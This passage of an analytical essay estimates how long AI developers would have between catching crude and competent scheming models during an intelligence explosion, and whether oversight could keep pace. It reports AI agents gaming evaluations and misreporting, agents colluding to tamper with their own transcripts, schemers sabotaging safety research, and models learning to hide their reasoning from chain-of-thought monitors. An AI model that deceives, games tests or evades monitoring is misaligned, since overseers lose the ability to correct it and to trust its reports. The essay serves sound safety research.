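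Cunningham and colleagues count chips as part of research effort, so they don't have to estimate r for labour alone. On their figures, research effort and software efficiency both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. It is based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which Cunningham and colleagues think are too generous. They also think the figure has been rising, so it may not stay below 15%.

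### Gains that appear only at large scale

If past software gains needed growing compute to work at all, fixed chips would be an even bigger obstacle. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this for language models. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Including published estimates for other improvements, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

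Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows with scale. It was about eightfold in small runs and about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. Extrapolating to 2023 puts the gain from switching to Transformers at a factor of 352. A better way of dividing compute between larger models and more training data added a factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, counted in orders of magnitude.

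The study's largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so its 2023 figures are long extrapolations. The study also didn't test better data or reinforcement learning, and it covers nothing after 2023. Still, the results make it less plausible that researchers could learn everything from small runs, since an improvement as important as the Transformer could look modest in a small test.

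Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem:

C = min(A, T) · T

In this model, capability (C) depends on the quality of the algorithms (A) and training compute (T). Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, they don't help without more chips. If competent scheming required more capability than that, a software-only explosion would never reach it, and the window would stay open until the developer had expanded its hardware. That could take a long time, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes two years to build.

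But the methods companies have found may work best at large scale because the companies expected more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past data can't show how well this would work, because no leading company has had to try it.

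### Work that AI can't yet speed up

Automation may also improve some parts of AI development but not others. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no compute, training would still need half as much as before. Software efficiency would double once, and the other five of the six doublings in the window would depend on the other stage. If the stage AI can't improve used only a tenth of the compute, efficiency could rise tenfold, which is a little over three doublings. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. A spurt would shorten the first part of the window, but the rest would pass at close to the old pace unless AI learned to improve the other stage too.

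*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar problem in the AI workforce. If AI researchers become cheaper to run but still can't do some essential tasks, the humans who do those tasks limit progress. If AI systems learn to do more tasks but don't get cheaper to run, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. A short window would therefore require both kinds of improvement. The simulations in *TasteVal* count against the claim that AI researchers must also get cheaper to run, because in most of them better judgement is enough by itself.

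### Limits on working in parallel

Another problem is how many researchers can usefully work at once. The standard equation assumes that doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce is. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a summary of his paper *The bounded parallelizability of R&D*. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

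AI research has the same limitation. Many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier steps, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work and find ways to combine their results. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. He describes three cases, each with a different effect on the window:

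- **It improves at least as fast as the workforce grows.** The usual calculations hold, and the window could shrink to weeks.
- **It improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than AI software in general.** Progress still accelerates, but less sharply, so the window shrinks less.
- **It improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth.** Automation may make the window shorter than it is today, but the window stops shrinking after that.

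Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues report a related experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI agent working on NanoGPT found cheap improvements at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of what a well-organised team could do.

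Trammell still thinks automating research would probably produce a technological explosion. Copies of the same AI system can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the switch from human to automated research could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. If the window opened around that switch, it could close before the limits on coordination had much effect.

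### Training time and the delay between rounds

Long training runs set a more concrete limit. Suppose a developer catches a crude schemer on 1 January, and competent scheming is three orders of magnitude of effective compute away. Each new model has ten times the effective compute of the last, takes three months to train, and can't help design the next until its training is finished. The first successor is ready at the end of March, the second at the end of June and the third at the end of September. The window lasts at least nine months, even if the design work takes no time.

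In general, the window's minimum length is the number of generations multiplied by the training time per generation. The table shows how this minimum changes for the same three-order window.

| Gain per generation | Generations | 3-month runs | 1-month runs | 1-week runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order | 6 | 18 months | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| One order | 3 | 9 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |
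| Three orders | 1 | 3 months | 1 month | 1 week |

The table is for runs that already have the stated length when the window opens, but a developer could also shorten runs during the window. Cutting them from three months to one on the same chips would reduce the compute per run to a third, a loss of about half an order of magnitude. This loss would occur only once, while every generation would take two months less. With gains of one order of magnitude per generation, four one-month runs would make up for the loss and cross the window in four months instead of nine.

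Larger gains per generation also shorten the window and leave fewer intermediate models to study. In the bottom row of the table, the developer goes straight from a crude schemer to a competent one.

A developer might not need a new main training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could keep improving the same model through further training and better tools, though they don't know how far this could go. Hobbhahn suspects that most scheming comes from reinforcement learning, which developers usually apply after the main training. If he is right, a model could go from crude to competent scheming between two main runs, and the three-month minimum would give no protection.

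*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies such delays more generally, using the term "generation time" for how long one round of the feedback loop takes. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, which is why they can predict infinite progress by a certain date. If every round takes some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds can happen by any date, so progress can't become infinite. It can still grow faster than exponentially if each round brings a bigger proportional gain than the last.

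Ord finds it plausible that each round would eventually bring the same proportional gain. Progress would then speed up while automation shortened the rounds, and settle at a fast but steady rate once the rounds couldn't get any shorter. If a round took at least a month and doubled software quality, a six-doubling window would last at least six months however late it opened. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, by contrast, a window that opened after nine doublings lasted less than six weeks.

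Some loops are much faster than this, such as when an AI system rewrites the tools and instructions around a model, which can take seconds. Ord expects the gains from such rewriting to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change, and he doubts that developers could shorten the more important loops indefinitely. He told Wiblin (2026) that AI self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible.

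He thinks even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous. It would cut the 27-month window to less than three months.

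## The view that oversight would speed up along with everything else

A shorter window would matter much less if developers could fit the same amount of oversight into it. On this view, safety depends on how much oversight developers complete for each step up in capability, no matter how quickly that step happens.

### What keeping pace would require

An AI system that can run capability experiments can probably also write tests for deception, read another model's transcripts, and test ways of training it to be honest. Chan and colleagues think that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, threats and defences could both move at the speed of AI systems and keep pace with each other. They contrast this with biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture vaccines and deliver them one patient at a time. Oversight of AI systems looks more like cybersecurity, since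 the work happens on computers. Chan and colleagues agree that AI could speed up safety research, but they consider reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem.

Oversight might even gain more from automation than capability research does. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that work on making AI systems trustworthy benefits more from extra labour, and less from extra compute, than capability research does. If he is right, the shortage of chips in a software-only explosion would slow safety work less, and safety work could need a smaller share of a company's effort over time.

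Oversight keeps pace if developers can finish the work they need to do before the window closes. In symbols:

F + (W − F)/a ≤ T/s

- T is how long the window would last at today's pace.
- s is how many times faster AI progress becomes.
- W is how long the necessary oversight would take at today's pace.
- F is the part of that work that nobody can speed up.
- a is how many times faster the rest of the oversight becomes.

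Suppose the window between crude and competent scheming would last 24 months at today's pace, and oversight needs 20 months of work. Four of those months can't be sped up, because people spend them reading reports, arguing about what the results mean and deciding whether to change the training. Without any acceleration, developers finish four months early. Now suppose AI progress and the other 16 months of oversight work both become ten times as fast. The window shrinks to 2.4 months. The 16 months shrink to 1.6, but the other four don't shrink, so oversight takes 5.6 months and finishes 3.2 months after the window closes.

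| Speed-up of both | Window | Oversight | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 20 months | 4 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | none |
| 4 times | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months short |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | 5.6 months | 3.2 months short |
| 20 times | 1.2 months | 4.8 months | 3.6 months short |

In this example, oversight falls behind as soon as progress more than doubles in speed, even though AI labour speeds up most of the oversight by the same factor. Adding AI overseers helps only up to a point. Even if they did their part instantly, the human part would still take four months, so oversight could not keep up with progress more than six times as fast as today's (24 ÷ 4). Amdahl's law describes the same effect in computing, where the steps of a program that have to run one after another limit how much extra processors can help.

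Developers could do some of the slow work in advance. If they finished 3.2 of the four months of it before the window opened, the remaining 0.8 months and the 1.6 months of accelerated work would just fit into 2.4 months. For example, they could decide who has the authority to stop a training run and what evidence would justify stopping it. But they couldn't study reports on schemers before anyone had caught them.

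The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The evidence so far is mostly about *a*, how much AI labour speeds up the parts of oversight it can do.

### Experiments with automated safety researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from Anthropic published in April 2026, gave AI agents an open problem in alignment: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main experiment, a small model judged which of two chatbot answers was better. A model about eight times as large had to learn from these imperfect judgements and outdo its teacher. The researchers scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

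performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers scores 1. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 total hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents chose their own experiments and shared findings and code with each other. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they were free to invent new methods while the researchers were adapting old ones.

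The methods didn't always work on other tasks. The best one also did well on mathematics and coding problems, but another succeeded on mathematics and failed on code. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that they had not got good enough judgements from the model, but did not try other ways of getting them.

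The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one, so they could ignore the teacher. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. The researchers patched some of these loopholes, and the agents found others. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing evaluations that the AIs doing the research can't game. People would still have to do much of that design work, at least at first.

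People also gave the agents research directions. The group progressed faster and ended with a higher score when each agent started with a different broad direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches. The newsletter Import AI (2026) described proposing research directions as the only meaningful role a human had played in the work.

By August, even that role looked less necessary. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents trained small open models for about half an hour per attempt and scored each method on several benchmarks. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models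 up to 4.7 times as large.

The study compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems that had human proposals, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the agents could test and revise about 150 methods, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs at all. The agents did no better in 30 further runs that started from a researcher's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

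An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the study's human researchers. So far, the experiments are stronger evidence that AI can make some safety research cheap and plentiful than that it can make a whole oversight programme ten times as fast.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what developers would need during an intelligence explosion, when each generation of AI systems would have to help align a more capable one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is impressive for 60 hours of work, though Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the score.

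All of these problems already had tests. Competent scheming would probably evade such tests, so an agent would have no reliable score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the study with a more cautious title, acknowledges that the findings may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Marius Hobbhahn suspects is the source of most scheming.

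Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability even if agents do most of the work. Half-hour experiments let the agents try hundreds of ideas, but some of the more serious failures might appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, and researchers would need many long runs to see them reliably. If each round of testing took five days, ten rounds of finding and fixing problems would take 50 days, however many AI researchers took part. That is about two thirds of the 2.4-month window in the example.

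### The case for slowing down late

If AI labour makes safety research faster, a company that can pause only briefly should choose the timing carefully. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote a roadmap for a company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months and is willing to give up much of that lead for safety. They recommend that the company keep building more capable systems until these could automate both AI research and technical safety research, then stop and use most of its remaining lead to make the systems safe.

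The main reason for waiting to pause is that a month's pause allows more safety research later on. A three-month pause yields six months' worth of safety research if AI has made that research twice as fast, and 30 months' worth if AI has made it ten times as fast. Researchers could also study systems much closer to the ones that worry them. In the 24-month example, a pause of 3.2 months would be enough to finish the oversight at tenfold speed. As long as the rest of the oversight sped up as much as AI progress did, the company would never need to pause for longer than the four months of human work.

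Greenblatt doesn't expect safety research to speed up that much. He estimates that it would be about three times as fast on average while AI systems go from speeding up AI research labour threefold to speeding it up 15-fold. In one estimate, he raises the speed-up of AI research to the power of 0.6 to get the speed-up of safety research, because safety researchers are less sure what they are looking for and their results are harder to verify. A tenfold speed-up of AI research would then mean a roughly fourfold speed-up of safety research (10^0.6 ≈ 4). In the example, the 16 months of accelerated work would take four months instead of 1.6. Oversight would take eight months in total, and the company would need to pause for more than five and a half months. The real gap might be narrower, because his figures are for research labour, and AI progress would speed up by less than that on a fixed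 stock of chips.

A late pause is also risky because the company would spend the months before it running increasingly capable systems that might be scheming, relying on monitoring and restrictions to prevent serious harm. If those methods stopped working before the pause, the company could face a substantial risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some of this risk in exchange for more time at the end. They would pause earlier if the company had an unusually large lead, or if its security were so poor that a rival was mostly advancing by stealing its work.

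Greenblatt and Larsen think that waiting even longer, until AI systems are better still at safety research, would stop helping because human understanding would limit the work. The company would have to hold smarter systems back until people understood their research well enough to be sure it was correct. In the example, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up during the pause would cut the accelerated work from 1.6 months to about five days, but the whole job would still take more than four months.

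Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, because the company has so little time. They also expect real companies to act much less reasonably, for example by building more capable systems too quickly while insisting for too long on keeping people in the loop.

### Handing over early

If human understanding is what limits oversight, a company could stop waiting for people to understand everything. It could do this through an early handoff, in which AI systems take over virtually all of the work of building their successors, making strategic decisions and managing risks from other companies. The aim would be to reduce F in the keeping-pace condition almost to zero.

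The argument depends on how much work there is to do. Suppose a rival is three months away from a runaway software explosion, and preparing for it safely would take people 25 to 125 years of research, which is 100 to 500 times the three months available. AI systems might get through that work on their own. They might think 50 times as fast as people and work three times as many hours, and having 100,000 of them in place of 1,000 people might multiply the pace by another 10 to 20.

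They couldn't do so if people had to check everything. Proponents of an early handoff think checking difficult conceptual research properly is about as hard as doing it, because the checkers must learn the new methods and develop their own intuitions. Even with AI help, checked work might be only ten times as fast as unaided human research. At that speed, the company would complete 30 months of work in three months, which is a tenth of the work it needs on the lowest estimate.

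The whole case depends on these numbers, and the range of 100 to 500 is an assumption that nobody has derived from evidence. If the workload were only ten times the lead time, human-checked research might be enough. Checking may also be easier than the argument assumes. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. However, those methods were mostly simple, and the researchers expect AI systems to produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward the systems only for results.

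Proponents want the handoff to go to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker systems are less likely to be schemers and less able to fool tests for scheming. Using them also leaves more of the company's lead for testing before the handoff and for the work that follows. Redwood Research's post suggests systems no more capable than top human experts, which might still run more than 30 times as fast as people.

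These first systems wouldn't have to be perfect. If they were trustworthy and sensible enough, they would use their position to make the next generation more trustworthy, and that generation would do the same for its successor. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach.

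Staying in the basin would take effort that the AI systems could otherwise spend on becoming more capable. Greenblatt describes this effort as a tax on capability research. With a tax of 100%, the systems would spend as much effort on staying trustworthy as on the capability gain, so a step that would otherwise take a month would take two. He thinks the tax could be negligible, but it could also be 1,000%, which would stretch the same step to 11 months. Overall, he guesses that after a good start, AI systems with about a month of lead time would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

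A good start is hard to achieve, though, and the post mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming in some other way. An early handoff would have to happen before AI systems could scheme competently, because nobody would check their work closely once the handoff was made. If it came too late, developers could hand the company's research to a system that had been deceiving them and had passed every test they had.

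### Overseers that scheme or make mistakes

AI overseers help only if they do the job honestly and well. A scheming AI would have good reason to sabotage safety research, since successful research might expose it. It could also plant hidden flaws in the next model, which Greenblatt and Larsen consider the most dangerous possibility before a handoff.

One reply is that sabotage shouldn't yet be a serious problem in the window between crude and competent scheming, because the best available oversight would still catch most scheming. But sabotage may be unusually easy to hide in safety research. An AI system might propose a weak test for deception on purpose or by mistake, and a reviewer who can't judge the test won't know that anything is wrong.

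Developers could also have several AI systems check each other, but the systems might not be independent. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had assigned to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Older, weaker models would be less likely to collude if used as monitors, but they would also miss more.

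Honest AI overseers could fail too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could persuade developers that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the AI researchers are scheming. They focus mainly on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next frontier model.

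Alignment research involves many tasks whose results are hard to measure, while capability researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful model is misaligned by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence and judge what it means. In most sciences later work eventually exposes a bad judgement, but AI developers might release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the mistake.

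Human researchers also make these mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those made by AI systems to be harder to catch. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people overlook. AI systems also make errors that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model it is testing. Reviewers would also have far more research to check and less time for each piece.

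Even if each study were sound, developers could misjudge the combined results. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of clearing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about six in a million, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, the chance could be close to 30%. Copies of one AI system share their training and many of their blind spots, so ten studies by ten copies may provide little more evidence than one.

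AI labour could multiply the number of tests and reports without giving developers much more reason to trust their conclusions. This possibility weakens the claim that a short window could contain as much oversight as a long one. The speed-up in oversight, a in the keeping-pace condition, would look large while the useful part of the work moved slowly.

There are two main proposals for making AI systems better at work that people can't easily check. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model may learn the wrong lesson, and nobody would have a reliable way to tell.

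The other proposal is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue over a claim until they narrow their disagreement to one point that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current versions of these methods would work for an overall verdict on safety. Experts would still disagree on some of the smaller questions, and the methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

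Wen and colleagues are more hopeful. They gave their agents the problem of learning from an unreliable teacher, which is a simple version of the difficulty. They argue that a general solution would let AI researchers make progress on problems that nobody can score directly. The best score of 0.97 is encouraging, but an attempt to use one of the leading methods in production failed, so a general solution is probably still some way off.

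Developers could at least test whether AI systems do good research when they can't check their own answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and seeing whether reviewers with AI help can find them. They also suggest giving AI systems research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ends, so that only the testers know the right answer. Greenblatt and Larsen mention a more expensive test, in which AI systems design a rocket without any trial runs and people then build it to see whether it flies. Building a rocket takes time, so a developer would have to start this test well before the window opened.

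## The view that the gap is not a fixed amount of progress

The calculations so far estimate how fast developers would cross a fixed gap between crude and competent scheming, such as three orders of magnitude of effective compute. Nobody has shown that the gap is fixed. It could depend on what developers do with the schemers they catch, which training methods they use, and how fast they are moving. If so, an intelligence explosion could change the size of the gap as well as the time developers take to cross it.

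### What would have to stay constant

Acceleration would shrink the window in raw compute as well as in calendar time, because training runs would hardly grow during the explosion. In the three-order example, the company's total computing over the window also falls. Suppose its stock of chips grows fivefold a year, as training runs have. Over two years, its chips would do about 15 times as much arithmetic as the original stock could do in one year. Over six months with a fixed stock, they would do half a year's worth. The company would cross the same capability gap with about a thirtieth of the computing, which would also have to cover its monitoring and its experiments on captured schemers.

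The gap can stay constant only when measured in effective compute, and even that is an assumption. Effective compute treats an order of magnitude from chips and one from software as equal because they add about the same amount of capability, but they may not make scheming equally hard to detect. At the ordinary pace, nearly half of the three orders of magnitude comes from more chips, which mostly means larger versions of familiar models. In a software-only explosion, all three come from new methods, and any of these might change how a model reasons or how much its developers can see. Software may already matter more than chips for the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

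The end of the window also depends on the overseers, because scheming counts as competent only if the best available oversight would probably miss it. Suppose oversight starts out ahead of the models' ability to conceal things, and the window closes when concealment catches up:

window in years = D ÷ (c·g − v)

window in orders of magnitude = g × window in years

- D is oversight's lead over concealment when the window opens.
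- c is how much concealment improves with each order of magnitude of effective compute.
- g is the growth of effective compute, in orders of magnitude per year.
- v is how much oversight improves each year.

With invented values of 2 for D, 1 for c and 0.5 for v, the window lasts two years at the ordinary pace of 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, so it spans three orders. If progress speeds up to six orders a year and oversight also improves four times as fast, the window lasts six months and still spans three orders. If oversight instead keeps improving at its old rate, the window lasts 4.4 months and spans only 2.2 orders.

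In this model, if oversight gains as much from each order of magnitude as it did before, acceleration changes only calendar time. Oversight that relies on people reading and arguing about reports would probably gain less.

### If developers remove the schemers they catch

Strawberry Calm, the source of the rough growth rates behind the two-year and six-month windows, doubts that there would be much of a crude phase. Developers who catch a model scheming can stop deploying it, train against the behaviour, or show their AI systems that it was caught, which makes scheming seem too risky. Unsuccessful scheming would therefore disappear quickly, and scheming would persist only once models were roughly capable enough to succeed at it.

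The table gives Strawberry Calm's estimates of the chance that lasting scheming first appears at each level, if it hasn't appeared at a lower one. Careful developers range from participants in an internationally coordinated project with ten years of lead time to a company that spends a two-to-nine-month lead on safety. The last column combines all the developers, weighted by Strawberry Calm's estimate of how likely each kind is, and assumes that lasting scheming arises at some point.

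| Capability level | Orders above 2025 models | Careful developer | 10 to 30 staff who care about safety | Almost nobody who cares | Share of first appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-6" | 6 | 2% | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Professional researcher | 12 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 37% |
| Best human | 18 | 10% | 30% | 70% | 35% |
| Superhuman | 24 | 10% | 12% | 12% | 10% |

("GPT-6" was a label for a hypothetical future level, and has nothing to do with the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.)

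The numbers for careful developers are low at the early levels because these developers would monitor a model's reasoning, internal activity and use of tools. They would also filter information about these safeguards out of the training data, so a model would have to work out for itself how to evade them. Even a weak schemer might be able to get past whatever safeguards a careless developer has.

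These numbers are rough judgements and are slightly inconsistent. Strawberry Calm puts the total chance that lasting scheming ever arises at 56%, but the entries multiply out to about 52%. A bigger limitation is that the levels are six orders of magnitude apart, so a three-order window could fall entirely between two neighbouring rows. We can't use the table to determine whether the crude phase would be long or short. The case for a short one rests on the premise that developers would quickly remove the scheming they caught.

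In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn gives a reason to doubt that the gap is a fixed amount of progress. After training against scheming, a model might be honest, or it might have learned to look honest, and its behaviour could be the same in both cases. If it has learned to look honest, the developer's training has turned a crude schemer into a competent one and ended the gap.

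Tests by Apollo Research also suggest that developers have made scheming rarer without getting rid of it, which would leave a real crude phase. *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) found that more capable models schemed more often and planned more thoroughly, though the rates of scheming varied a lot between tasks. The released version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less than an earlier version of the same model. However, these tests used artificial situations that gave models an opportunity to scheme, and a company might respond more forcefully to a schemer it caught in its own research.

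If removal did work, it would reverse the claim about acceleration. Suppose developers always need two weeks to remove a schemer. Each episode of crude scheming would then last two weeks however fast AI was progressing, but its length in effective compute would grow from about 0.06 orders of magnitude at the ordinary pace to about 0.23 in the explosion.

Years could still pass between the first crude schemer and the first competent one, but for most of that time developers would have no active schemer to learn from. They could still study scheming by keeping copies of the models they caught, or by training schemers on purpose, as Ryan Greenblatt proposes.

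### Models that reason without writing

Even if crude schemers lasted, new model designs could make them competent sooner. Much current oversight relies on reading a model's written reasoning. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, a model can do only so much in one step of computation, a limit researchers call its depth. On a harder problem, the model writes down an intermediate result, which monitors can read, and uses it as input for the next step. A model that can do more in a single step needs to write less, which leaves monitors with less to read.

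Recurrent depth lets a model do more per step by processing the same text several times. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind GPT-6 Astra improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

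Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI attributes most of this decline in monitorability to Astra's greater general ability. If this is right, models get better at concealment as they become more capable, and the gap between crude and competent scheming could be a roughly fixed amount of effective compute. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains a large part of the decline, but argues that it is too big to fit the earlier trend. If so, something else also improved concealment, and the gap isn't fixed. He hopes OpenAI is wrong, because a developer could correct a faulty training method but could hardly stop its models from becoming more capable.

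In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, that research also found that reinforcement learning reduced this control. But Tomek Korbak of OpenAI reported that control increased during reinforcement learning in Astra. If the same kind of training can reduce control in one generation and increase it in the next, an order of magnitude of progress doesn't produce a predictable amount of concealment, which fits badly with a fixed gap.

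In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI later studied what affects two abilities that make reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI found that better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and some architecture changes helped models solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models could give models more control over their written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover also finds that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning.

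Better pretraining is a form of general progress, so its effect is compatible with a fixed gap. The other causes are choices about how to build and train a model, and automated researchers would try far more of these in a year than people do. If their employer rewarded them only for capability, they would have no reason to reject an architecture that hid more of a model's reasoning. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, automated researchers develop such an architecture.

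The explosion itself could therefore shrink the gap in effective compute, which would shorten the window more than the faster pace alone would. The window wouldn't necessarily close, because monitors can also watch what a model does. Korbak said that monitors that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions still worked reliably.

### Training that teaches concealment

Training can teach a model to hide things without making it more capable. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, rewarded models partly according to what a monitor found in their reasoning. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved, but with too much they hid their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. A developer who judged such a model by its written reasoning alone would overestimate how well it behaved. Because this concealment is hard to notice, the study suggests that developers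 might have to give up the benefits of such training to keep reasoning readable.

Cheating without mentioning it isn't always scheming, since a model can leave something out without meaning to deceive. But if a scheming model went through the same change, it could move towards competent scheming without any gain in effective compute. Two versions of a model with the same algorithms, chips and general ability could differ in whether their scheming is crude or competent.

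Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Acceleration would make this harder, because a company that changed its training methods ten times as often would have ten times as many chances to teach concealment by accident, and less time to check each change.

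Training can also make a model easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it gives the model no direct reason to learn how to fool one. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. A developer could use such training to keep scheming crude for longer. But a competent schemer might learn to write reasoning that accurately predicts its actions and still leaves out its motives.

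The simple model of the window can show how much these changes might matter. The table uses the same invented numbers as before.

| Case | Length in effective compute | Length on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 3 orders | 2 years |
| Explosion, with oversight improving four times as fast | 3 orders | 6 months |
| Explosion, with oversight improving at its old rate | 2.2 orders | 4.4 months |
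| Old oversight rate, and each order adds twice as much concealment | 1.0 order | 2.1 months |
| Old oversight rate, and a training mistake halves oversight's initial lead | 1.1 orders | 2.2 months |
| Old oversight rate, with both changes | 0.5 orders | 1 month |

On these numbers, the faster pace alone cuts the window from two years to six months, and the other changes could cut it to one month. Training that made reasoning easier to monitor would increase oversight's lead and lengthen the window.

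### Obvious schemers that developers deploy anyway

Scheming could also stay crude for much longer than these examples assume. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks safety researchers underrate the possibility that the first transformatively powerful AI systems will be fairly obvious schemers that aren't especially good at it, and that their developers will deploy them anyway, out of recklessness or under intense competitive pressure. Better tests for scheming would then be of little use, because developers would already know that their systems were scheming. Developers would need better ways to limit the harm those systems could do.

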